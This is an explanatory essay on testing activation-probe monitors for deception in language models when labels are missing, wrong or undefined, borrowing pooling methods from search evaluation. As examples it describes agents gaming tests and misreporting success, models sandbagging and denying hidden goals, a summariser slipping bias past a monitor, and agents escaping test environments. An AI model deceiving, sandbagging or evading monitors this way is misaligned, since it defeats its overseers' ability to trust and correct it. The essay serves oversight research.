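# Evaluating activation monitors for deception when the labels are incomplete

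## What is an activation monitor, and why are the labels for testing it incomplete?

An activation monitor is a classifier that reads the internal state of a language model, called the subject model, and scores how likely that model is to be deceiving someone or acting with harmful intent. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations, which developers can record while the model runs. The monitor scores a transcript, which is the record of one conversation or of one task the model carried out with tools.

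The main alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the transcript and judges it. One argument for using activations instead is that they are cheaper to monitor. The subject model computes them anyway, so the probe is the only extra expense, whereas a second model of similar ability can double the cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that its best probes for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks performed about as well as Google's own language models on the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put such probes into the public versions of Gemini. Another argument, specific to deception, is that text monitors rely heavily on the reasoning a model writes down, and *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) points out that models are becoming more capable without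 written reasoning.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe. Its designer picks one layer, often near the middle of the network. For a transcript of n tokens that layer yields n lists of activations, x₁ to xₙ. The probe consists of one more list of the same length, w, which one can picture as a direction in the space of activations. Multiplying w and xⱼ entry by entry and adding up the products (the dot product, w·xⱼ) gives token j its score. The further the activations point along w, the higher the score. In the version that Kramár and colleagues set out, the probe then averages over the tokens:

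f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The monitor adds a constant b, maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the transcript if that number exceeds a threshold τ.

A training procedure adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible. The probe therefore learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may be deception or something that happened to accompany it.

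*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tests a deception probe that illustrates how many choices go into building a monitor. The researchers used short factual statements, each placed after an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They cut the last five words off every statement and trained the probe on the activations at the last five remaining tokens. In use, the probe averages its token scores over everything the subject model wrote in the message, apart from its reasoning. To set the threshold τ, the researchers ran the probe on ordinary answers to ordinary requests and chose the value at which it flagged 1% of them. This sets a tolerable false-alarm rate for those answers, but they may look little like the text the monitor is later used on.

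Averaging can hide a short run of high scores in a long transcript. Suppose ten consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.05, barely above that of a transcript where every token scores 0. The maximum is 5, and so is the highest mean over any ten consecutive tokens. Kramár and colleagues tried both of these rules and found that probes built on a maximum worked better on long inputs than probes that average. But one stray high-scoring token among thousands can set off a monitor that uses the maximum.

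Some more elaborate designs read several layers at once. Others ask the subject model a question afterwards, such as "did you lie?", and read the activations at its answer. All of these monitors can be tested in the same way, because each produces one number per transcript and flags the transcript if that number crosses a threshold.

### Counting hits and false alarms

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive. An activation monitor, B, flags 1,000 transcripts, 60 of which are deceptive.

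| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by B | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 98,960 | 99,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The deceptive transcripts are the positives and the honest ones are the negatives. Recall is the share of positives that the monitor flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are positives, here 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the monitor flags, here 940 out of 99,900, or about 0.94%. The base rate is the share of positives in the whole set, here 0.1%. Search engine researchers used the same table early on, as Sanderson recounts in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (2010). They call the false positive rate "fallout" and seldom report it.

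Plain accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is nearly useless at such base rates. Monitor B is right on 99.02% of transcripts, but a monitor that never flags anything is right on 99.9%. Similarly, in an example from a University of Cambridge lecture on search, a search engine finds 20 of the 80 relevant documents among a million and returns 40 irrelevant ones, which makes it very slightly less accurate than an engine that returns nothing. Cooney and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of negatives that the monitor does not flag. B's balanced accuracy is about 80%.

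A monitor's precision depends partly on the base rate, and test sets often have a different base rate from real traffic. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested their probes on sets that were half positives and half negatives. This is reasonable because it keeps the figures comparable across training conditions. But with recall at 60% and a false positive rate of 0.94%, B's precision would be about 98% on such a set, compared with 6% on the traffic in the table.

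All these figures are for one threshold. Lowering τ raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ordering. A monitor with a high AUROC can still leave reviewers with many honest transcripts to read. Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.7% for their strongest probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent secretly pursues a second goal. At that AUROC, a deceptive transcript would on average rank below about 1,300 of the 99,900 honest transcripts in the table.

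### Missing, wrong and undefined labels

Filling in the whole table requires knowing which of the 100,000 transcripts are deceptive. A developer who runs B on real traffic knows much less. They can fill in the top row and calculate precision by reading the 1,000 flagged transcripts. To calculate recall, they also need to count the 40 deceptive transcripts that B missed, shown in the row below. Those are among the 99,000 transcripts that nobody has read.

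Filling in the missing labels means reading more transcripts. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021), which describes a search evaluation on COVID-19 research, assumes that an assessor can judge 50 articles an hour for one topic. At that pace, 100,000 transcripts would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. Long agent transcripts would take longer.

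Labels can also be wrong, because the assessor misread the transcript or lacked a fact that would have changed the verdict. Hollinsworth and colleagues put the error rate in their 163,016 training transcripts at 0.74%, but they measured it against the verdicts of a language model working from a written definition, so the rate itself depends on an assessor's judgment. Errors at that rate do little damage in a training set split evenly between falsehoods and honest answers, but they would do a great deal in the invented traffic. If assessors mislabelled honest transcripts there at the same rate, about 740 would be labelled "deceptive", compared with only 100 transcripts that are actually deceptive.

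In other cases the label is undefined. For example, if someone tells a model to play a swindler and the model lies in character, the definition of deception may not settle whether the model has deceived anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labels for strategic deception require claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and that for current models these claims may not be determinately true or false. Reading such a transcript more closely does not help, and two careful assessors can disagree about the label without either making a mistake.

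A finished dataset usually doesn't show which defect a label has. A transcript can be marked "honest" because nobody read it, because someone misread it, or because someone made an arbitrary decision.

### What search evaluation has to offer

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have worked with missing labels for decades. Their main tool is the test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of topics (written statements of what someone wants to find), and relevance judgments that record which documents answer which topic. A search system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic, and researchers use the judgments to compute a score from these lists.

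The early collections had complete judgments. Sanderson describes how Cyril Cleverdon built one with 1,400 documents and 221 questions at Cranfield in England in the 1960s. Cleverdon's students checked every document against every question, more than 300,000 pairs, and the people who had written the questions judged whatever the students found. Larger collections made this impractical. The TREC-8 collection of 1999, from the Text REtrieval Conference run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, so judging every pair would have taken 26 million decisions. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) report in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* that the assessors made 86,830, so they looked at about 0.3% of the documents for an average topic.

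The 0.3% that TREC's assessors read was a pool of the documents that a group of competing systems had ranked highest. Roberts and colleagues explain that they didn't sample at random because relevant documents are so rare that a random sample small enough to read can be expected to contain none. Pooling greatly reduces the number of documents to read, but it can bias the evaluation towards the systems that contributed to the pool.

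The parts of a search evaluation correspond closely to those of a monitor test, though this is an inference, since the search researchers were not writing about monitors.

| Search evaluation | Monitor evaluation |
|---|---|
| Documents | Transcripts |
| Topic, with its account of what counts as relevant | Definition of deception |
| Search system and its ranked list | Monitor and the transcripts sorted by score |
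| Relevance judgments | Labels |
| Pool of highly ranked documents | Flagged transcripts sent to assessors |

In the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees distinguishes incompleteness, where nobody has judged a document, from inconsistency, where assessors judge the same document differently. Missing labels in monitor testing correspond to incompleteness, while wrong and undefined labels both appear as inconsistency. Search researchers have had less need to separate wrong labels from undefined ones, because a document's relevance depends on who is searching. TREC's organisers tried to have the person who wrote a topic also judge its documents, and that person's opinion largely determined which documents counted as relevant.

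No one can simply decide whether a model is lying, because a lie, as Cooney and colleagues define it, is a false statement that the model believes to be false. Sometimes the transcript reveals that belief, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed. Hollinsworth and colleagues call this a contextual falsehood. Other falsehoods are introspective, meaning that labelling them requires knowledge about the model that the transcript doesn't contain. In one experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues, two models trained to have different secret goals both denied having the same goal. Only one of them had that goal and was lying, but the two transcripts had the same form, so an assessor with only the text would have to guess. In such cases, the label has to come from the model's training history, or from questioning the model in a setting where it has no reason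 to lie.

A monitor test with a single definition of deception also has only one topic, while a search experiment averages over fifty or so, which reduces the effect of unusual ones. Topics can differ widely. In the COVID-19 evaluation, assessors found 7.9% of the judged articles relevant for a topic on hand sanitiser and 77.3% for one on the immune reaction known as a cytokine storm. Splitting the transcripts by scenario provides some of the benefit of multiple topics, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena. In all of them, however, the bad behaviour began with an instruction to pursue a hidden task, so they are less varied than fifty separate topics.

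Positives are probably also rarer for monitors. Roberts and colleagues list 699 fully or partly relevant articles on the origin of the coronavirus in a collection of 191,175, or about 0.37%, compared with 0.1% in the invented example. That gap is not large, but positives could be far rarer in real traffic. Tyagi and Heimersheim designed their experiments for a future in which developers have thousands of honest transcripts and perhaps one to three verified cases of misalignment.

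Finally, test collections and monitor evaluations have different purposes. Voorhees insists that test collections are for comparing systems and that the absolute value of a score means little. Someone deciding whether to rely on a monitor wants an absolute figure for how many deceptive transcripts it misses.

### Two monitors on the same traffic

The invented case also includes a text monitor, A. Like B, it flags 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts, 60 of them deceptive, so both monitors have 60% recall, 6% precision and a false positive rate of about 0.94%. They have only 300 flagged transcripts in common.

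| | Transcripts | Deceptive | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 300 | 40 | 13% |
| Only A flags | 700 | 20 | 2.9% |
| Only B flags | 700 | 20 | 2.9% |
| Neither flags | 98,300 | 20 | 0.02% |

Running both monitors catches 80 deceptive transcripts instead of 60, but requires reading 1,700 flagged transcripts instead of 1,000. An evaluator has to fill in the "Deceptive" column by reading transcripts. Reading only A's flags finds 60 positives and none of the 20 that only B catches, so B looks worse than it is. Reading both monitors' flags finds 80 positives. The other 20 are scattered among the 98,300 unflagged transcripts, or one in every 4,915, so an assessor reading 50 transcripts an hour would take about 98 hours on average to find each one.

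## When can a transcript be labelled deceptive at all?

The count of 100 deceptive transcripts in the invented example assumed that an assessor can tell whether a transcript is deceptive by reading it. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that assessors often can't do this for strategic deception. They examined the test sets in use in 2025, tried variations of their own, and concluded that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues consider this the biggest obstacle to research on detecting deception.

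### What the label means

Philosophers disagree about what deception is. The traditional definition, causing someone to believe something false, also covers people who mislead others by accident. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that some writers think a speaker can deceive without believing the statement is false, and some give weight to omissions.

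Two narrower notions matter for monitors. One is lying as Cooney and colleagues define it, which doesn't depend on the model's purpose. The other is strategic deception, which Smith and colleagues study and which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Either can occur without the other. An agent that skips the one test it expects to fail and reports that every test it ran has passed may be deceiving its user, but it hasn't lied. A model that gives a wrong answer because the user asked for one has said something it believes to be false, but it hasn't fooled anyone.

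Smith and colleagues choose the more demanding notion of deception because the risk they have in mind is a model that plans its deception. Such a model could behave well whenever it suspects a test, so measurements of its behaviour might miss the problem. Chatbots that flatter their users also mislead them, but developers can measure flattery in the outputs and train against it.

Outputs alone cannot show whether a model meets this definition. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that tosses two coins. The first determines whether the program trades on inside information, and the second whether it discloses the trade. In a quarter of runs, the program trades and conceals it. An assessor would probably call those runs deceptive, but nothing in the program selects concealment for its effect on anyone.

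### Reflex, role-play and changed beliefs

A model can mislead people by reflex. Smith and colleagues explain this with a scale borrowed from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but it does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, and only this kind of deception is strategic. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum than to the poker player.

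In their harder case, a model summarises loan applications and a second copy of the model decides each one from the summary. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. The summaries could look the same either way, so it is unclear whether a deception monitor should flag them.

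One way to test whether a model is trying to mislead someone is to change the circumstances. A dog that whines at the door in order to play outside, and keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, has probably learned a trick without considering what the owner believes. Shkolnikov proposes a similar comparison for a well-known test in which a model plays a stock trader and receives an inside tip. A model that traded on the tip protects its gains by denying it, whereas a model that didn't trade gains nothing by falsely confessing. If the model favours the false answer only after trading, it probably does so partly because misleading someone benefits it. Such comparisons take many runs and describe the model's tendencies, so they leave some doubt about any single transcript.

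Labels are also open to doubt when a model is role-playing, and many test sets get models to lie by giving them a part in a story. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but added stage directions such as "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" around the assurance. The answer counts as dishonest under MASK's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the scene was real. They compare such answers to lines from an actor or a novelist, whose audience knows the lines are fiction.

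Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether each prompt looked like one they would meet in real use. The larger and newer models rated most parts of MASK as unrealistic, and much less realistic than a set of prompts from real developers. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. This evidence is only suggestive because, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, asking about realism may itself raise a suspicion that the model didn't have when it answered the prompt.

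The stock-trading test has the same weakness. Its prompt gives the model a name, Alpha, and an elaborate persona, and Shkolnikov objects that the experimenters therefore supplied the role and the objective. Neither paper treats such behaviour as harmless. A trading agent that conceals real trades does damage whether or not it is playing a role, and a developer may still want the monitor to flag it.

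A prompt can also change what the model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and count the model as lying if it contradicts that belief in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. By the usual standard, Gemini would be lying whenever it then called itself Qwen. But when they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it generally still said it was Qwen. The same request almost always made it give its real identity in the MASK scenarios, and also worked when the system prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". They conclude that the plain statement had changed the model's belief, and that "I am Qwen" was therefore an honest answer. However, Gemini may only have been following the system prompt, since a model doing that might also ignore a request to stop role-playing if it hadn't been told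 to pretend.

All these doubts are about what a model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behaviour. This works fairly well for animals, because observers can guess that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, observers are unsure of the goals too, and in a chat the model's only actions are further statements. Several combinations of beliefs and goals may therefore fit the transcript equally well.

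### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each useful but insufficient alone. One is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, few people would dispute the label. But every positive in the test set would then contain such a statement, so a monitor that only detects talk of deception could get a perfect score. Deception the model didn't put into words would count as honest, although catching it is one of the main reasons to read activations.

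Researchers can also build a model organism, which is a model trained to show a known bad behaviour so that they can test detectors on it. This training shapes what the model does more directly than what it believes, so it may produce just another reflex. They can instead implant a belief by training the model on invented documents in which the belief is true. They then have to check whether the model adopted the belief, which is less likely if the belief is implausible. Also training the model to hide the belief makes this check harder.

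Agents doing real tasks provide better evidence because their actions can contradict what they say. For example, a transcript can show a coding agent altering a test so that its faulty program passes, then reporting success. But real tasks also allow more innocent explanations, and Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of 2025 never deceived strategically in such settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues recount that agents have since escaped their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and attempted to mislead people. Natural examples of deception are therefore now less hypothetical, but they are still as hard to explain.

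Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a detector trained on simple lies could also work on strategic ones, but nobody could show that it does without confident labels for strategic deception. In an appendix, they suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good liars play a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector provides some information. But it may only have learned which role in the game tends to go with lying, and the win rate doesn't measure how many lies it missed.

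The remaining workaround is to look for statements the model believes are false, regardless of its intentions. Cooney et al. and Hollinsworth et al. both did this.

### Knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues define a transcript as containing a knowing falsehood if the model's final reply asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything that came before the reply. Misleading truths don't count, so a monitor built for this target may miss the agent that skipped a test. A true statement does count if the model believes it is false, as when a model wrongly thinks that a file is missing but reports that it is there.

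An assessor who applies this definition has to check every assertion in the reply. MASK checks only one, and Smith and colleagues show what this can miss. In one scenario, the staff of a church know that it has rodents, and a visitor asks the model whether the staff are aware of any. The model answers that they are, so MASK's procedure marks the answer as honest, even though the model also invents a pest control company and claims that the rodents stay away from the sanctuary.

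The definition still requires a way to establish belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds.

| Ground for belief | Example | Is it visible in the transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the context | A tool reports that a test failed, and the model says it passed | Yes |
| Neutral elicitation | The model gives one answer when nothing is at stake and another under pressure | No, it takes further runs of the model |
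| Training | Developers trained the model to pursue a goal, and it denies having the goal | No, it takes knowledge of the training |

A falsehood is contextual when the context contains evidence that it is false. The deception label then holds for any competent model that might have written the reply, so researchers can reuse the transcript to test monitors on many subject models. The assessor still assumes that the model took in the evidence. If an agent overlooks a failed test in a long log and reports success, it has made a mistake rather than lied.

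The other two grounds give introspective falsehoods, which Hollinsworth and colleagues demonstrated with a model organism. When its system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. It did so in 158 of 159 held-out questions for enterprise customers and in none of 159 for free-tier customers. When interrogated, it always denied having such a goal, whichever tier the customer was on. The denial is a lie in the enterprise case and apparently true in the free-tier case, but the two system prompts differ only in the line that states the customer's tier. To tell the lie from the true denial, an assessor would have to notice that line and know how the model was trained to respond to it.

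False claims about well-known facts are an exception. Anyone can label the claim that Paris is in Spain as deceptive, because almost every model has learned that it isn't. Hollinsworth and colleagues call such falsehoods pseudo-contextual.

For neutral elicitation, they used multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test. They asked each question ten times and kept it only if the model chose the same letter every time. Then they added a hint, an answer key that pointed to a different letter. If the model switched without mentioning the key in its answer, they labelled the transcript deceptive. This left between 197 and 601 questions per model. A model might sincerely defer to an answer key, so the difficulty with changed beliefs applies here too. The researchers partly avoided it by asking afterwards whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. A "yes" would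 be false even if the model had sincerely changed its mind.

Elicitation can also fail because the experimenters have the facts wrong. In a test set called Harm Pressure, models answer questions about dangerous science, and the user says that a correct answer will help to build a weapon. If a model usually gets the question right but now gets it wrong, the transcript is labelled as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the source of these questions, and it found a wrong, ambiguous or missing answer in about 30% of them. For transcripts from one subject model, the checker disputed the reference answer in 34% of those labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Some transcripts labelled as lies may therefore contain correct answers, although the checker makes mistakes too.

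An answer can also be knowingly false without being an attempt to deceive. On an earlier version of the same test, Smith and colleagues saw the model Gemma 3 27B choose a wrong letter and then tell the user that the choice was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the plan.

### Do model organisms believe what they deny?

The makers of a model organism with a hidden goal know what they trained it to do, which makes the organism a promising source of introspective lies, but they know less about what it believes. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of organisms with public weights and judged that none came with enough evidence of belief to support high-confidence claims about lie detectors.

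| Model organisms | Evidence of belief from their makers | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock, Sandbagging Auditing Games, AuditBench | None beyond the trained behaviour | The model may not know what it is doing |
| Taboo, Secret Side Constraint, Soft-Trigger | The model handles secrets or trigger phrases that its training data didn't contain | It may have learned a general pattern without any belief |
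| Gender Secret | Answers to indirect questions fit the gender that the model learned to assume | New tests suggest a less stable belief |

Most of these organisms conceal something simple. Password Lock models underperform unless the prompt contains a password, and Taboo models give hints about a secret word that they never say. The Sandbagging Auditing Games paper says that its own models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). If such a model says that it always does its best, it may be sincere, and a monitor that scores the statement as honest may be right.

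Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms that write out their hidden beliefs in their reasoning but deny them in their answers. Because the training data included such reasoning, the models might only have learned to recite it. The researchers tested two of the designs on new kinds of questions, where the belief was relevant but not asked about. Their Gender Secret models learned to assume that the user is a woman or, in another version, a man. To translate "I went to the bakery" into French, such a model has to choose between a feminine and a masculine verb form.

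The Gender Secret models built on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the intended gender in 60% of cases on average, and those built on the newer Qwen 3.6 27B in 78%. An earlier male version by other researchers assumed a male user 49% of the time, and an earlier female version assumed the wrong gender 23% of the time. Even a fully consistent model would score below 100%, because a good answer doesn't always require a belief about the user's gender. The female versions are probably the stronger test, since a model that knows nothing about the user may well choose masculine forms.

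The other design, the Maths Sandbagger, answers maths questions wrongly in English and correctly in other languages. Its reasoning mentioned underperforming on purpose for an average of 94% of the new maths questions, some of which were disguised as puzzles from hedge fund interviews.

Asking a model directly is unreliable because some models confess falsely. Llama 3.3 70B, the most common base for earlier model organisms, is prone to this. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version, which had not been trained as a model organism, 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and similar matters, and it falsely confessed on four. When asked about four specific bad habits that it didn't have, it confessed in 17.5% to 20% of cases, while two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

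### The circularity of verified lies

To prove that a model is lying, experimenters must show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which Cooney and colleagues admit is already a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose in at least one setting, so a monitor's recall on those lies probably overstates its recall on all lies. Cooney and colleagues identified the lies in their own test set by reading the model's reasoning. They discarded every denial whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, and they warn that this favours a text monitor that also reads the reasoning.

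Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only clear cases when they studied Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and they used only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. This excluded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. The remaining labels are cleaner, but a monitor in real use also has to score the doubtful answers.

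The Maths Sandbagger shows how hard it is to avoid this circularity. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes could barely tell its denials from honest answers, but did much better on the other model organisms. A second method, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations, also did worst on the Maths Sandbagger. But when an example of the model's sandbagging appeared earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. They take this as evidence that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it without such an example.

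They may be right. A model can act on a disposition in one context and have no access to it in another. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it says it. Yet in the reasoning behind these denials, the model did state that it was trained to underperform. Treating a detector's failure as evidence against the label is also risky, because if researchers always did so, no test could count against a detector.

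How much verification a test needs depends on its purpose. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many for finding misbehaviour, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95%". For the weak hope, it may be enough to show that a model organism does something harmful and that the detector helps to catch it, but the strong hope requires verifying what the model organism believes.

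### Harmful intent in requests and actions

Monitors for harmful intent avoid many of these difficulties when the intent is the user's, because an assessor can label the text without judging what the model believes. The probes of Kramár and colleagues are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the main evidence is the request itself. Prompts from collections of attacks serve as positives, and ordinary traffic and harmless security questions serve as negatives. McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect high-stakes conversations, which an assessor can also identify from the text.

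A visible request can still leave the label open, because experts use the same vocabulary as attackers. According to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), this leads to false alarms when probes screen conversations about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, expresses the problem as a formula:

H = h(T, I, C)

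Whether a request is harmful depends on its text, what the person intends, and the context, including the person's role and authorisation. An assessor sees only the text and whatever it reveals about intent and context. For example, someone investigating a break-in with permission and someone planning one may ask similar questions about the same malicious program. Schwarz therefore labels only the action that the text asks for, and makes no claim about hidden motives or actual permission.

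This makes the labels manageable, but the choice of examples still matters a lot. Schwarz collected 450 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless on the same topic. Probes on five models had separated broad collections of harmful and harmless requests with AUROCs above 99%. At thresholds chosen on those collections, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the main set of 70 pairs, but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

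The commands an agent runs may reveal little about whether it intends harm. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on BashArena, a set of system administration tasks. They assigned some agents a hidden second task, so they knew which agents had one. One hidden task required the agent to disable a firewall. But 610 of the 628 ordinary tasks involved a database that the agent could reach only by changing the firewall's settings, and some honest agents switched the firewall off while looking for a fault and restored it later. An assessor can judge such a step only by comparing it with what the user asked for.

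## How does the choice of transcripts to label favour some monitors?

Under any definition of deception, assessors can read only a small share of the transcripts, so someone has to choose which ones. In the invented traffic, reading only the transcripts that monitor A flagged made monitor B look worse than it is. Researchers have measured this error, called pool bias, since the 1990s, though only for search systems.

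### Depth-k pooling

TREC built its early collections by depth-k pooling, which works as follows for each topic.

1. Each participating system ranks the documents from most to least likely to be relevant.
2. The organisers take the top k documents from each ranking.
3. They merge these lists, remove duplicates and hide which system ranked which document.
4. An assessor reads every document in the pool and labels it relevant or not relevant.
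5. The organisers count every other document as not relevant and score all the systems, including those that didn't contribute to the pool.

For TREC-8, k was 100, and Voorhees and colleagues report that 71 of the 129 submitted rankings contributed to the pools. Without overlap, each topic's pool would have had 7,100 documents. The average pool had about 1,737 because the rankings often had the same documents in their top 100.

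The assumption in step 5 is almost never exactly true, since some relevant documents usually lie outside the pool. This does little harm if few documents are missed, or if missing them hurts all systems equally. In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees calls a collection fair if it isn't biased against any system that helped to build it, and reusable if it is also fair to systems that didn't.

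An evaluator can pool transcripts in the same way, by taking the k highest-scoring ones from each monitor. If k is 1,000, the pool for monitors A and B contains the 1,700 transcripts that at least one of them flags. Both monitors have a true recall of 60%, but their measured recall depends on which monitor's flagged transcripts the assessors read.

| Transcripts labelled | Positives found | A's measured recall | B's measured recall |
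|---|---|---|---|
| A's flags only | 60 | 60/60 = 100% | 40/60 = 67% |
| A's and B's flags | 80 | 60/80 = 75% | 60/80 = 75% |
| All 100,000 | 100 | 60/100 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |

Labelling only A's flags also lowers B's measured precision from 6% to 4%, because the 20 positives that only B catches count as false alarms. Labelling both monitors' flags makes the comparison fair, but overstates each monitor's recall by 15 percentage points.

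*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason why such a comparison is stable. Once assessors have read everything that two systems returned for a topic, the number of hits for each system is fixed. Each system's recall is its hits divided by the same total of known positives, so finding more positives elsewhere lowers both recalls by the same factor and keeps their order.

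This protection doesn't extend to a monitor added later. Suppose a third monitor, C, also flags 60 positives, and 15 of them are among the 20 that A and B both missed. If the pool of labels from A's and B's flags is reused for C, its measured recall is 45/80, or 56%, compared with 75% for the other two. Once assessors have also read the transcripts C flagged, they know of 95 positives, and all three monitors have a measured recall of 60/95, or 63%.

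### Leaving systems out

In 1998 Justin Zobel devised what is now called the leave-out-uniques test to estimate how much a newcomer like C would lose. He took a system that had contributed to the pool, deleted from the judgments every relevant document that only this system had supplied, and scored the system again. If its score hardly changed, other systems had found most of what it found, and a real newcomer would probably get a fair score too.

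The scores were usually mean average precision (MAP). For a topic with R known relevant documents, average precision is

AP = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_R) / R

where Pᵢ is the precision of the ranking down to the i-th relevant document, or zero if the system never retrieved that document. MAP is the mean of AP over all topics.

Removing the relevant documents that only one system had found changed that system's score by an average of 0.5% on the TREC-5 collection and 2.2% on TREC-3. A change of assessors can shift scores by as much, so Zobel judged comparisons between systems to be reliable. He also concluded that the pools had missed many relevant documents, so measured recall was too high. Similarly, when assessors label the transcripts flagged by either of the two monitors, the comparison between the monitors is reliable but their measured recall is too high.

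TREC's organisers later made the test stricter by removing everything that only one research group had supplied, since a group's systems tend to be similar. TREC-8 still passed, with an average change of 0.8%. Two collections for searching across languages did worse, with average changes of 6.3% and 8.0%, because few groups had worked on some of the languages.

In the invented traffic, the test deletes the 20 positives that only B flags. A and B were tied at 75% recall, but after the deletion A's recall rises to 100% and B's falls to 67%. Most monitor evaluations compare only a few monitors, so each monitor may supply a large share of the known positives.

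However, the test can miss unfairness when all the systems in a pool work alike. They find and miss the same items, so removing one changes almost nothing and the pool passes. An evaluator who pooled the flags of five text monitors might see the pool pass and still have labels that are unfair to an activation monitor.

### How obvious matches crowd a pool

TREC's organisers met this problem in 2005, when they built a collection called AQUAINT from 1,033,461 news articles. They reused 50 topics from an older collection about half that size. A varied group of fifty systems contributed to the pools. Because there were so many, the assessors could read only the top 55 documents from each, rather than the usual 100, but experiments on older collections had suggested that this was deep enough.

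Chris Buckley of Sabir Research produced one submission, sab05ror1, by searching for the 250 terms that occurred most often in the relevant documents of the older collection, instead of the topic's own words. Its score was only slightly above the median, but of the 2,750 documents it added to the pools, about 405 were relevant ones that no other system had supplied. Without them, its MAP fell by 24%, from 0.266 to 0.202. The next largest fall was 12%, for the best system in the pool, and no other system lost more than 8%.

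To find what the other 49 systems had missed, Buckley, Voorhees and two colleagues measured how often the words of a topic's title appeared in the documents that assessors had judged relevant. A typical title word appeared in roughly 59% of these documents in the older collection and 72% in AQUAINT, and the percentage was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics. Among the relevant documents that only sab05ror1 had supplied, the percentage was 53%. AQUAINT evidently contained relevant documents with fewer title words, but the other systems had ranked them too low to reach the pool.

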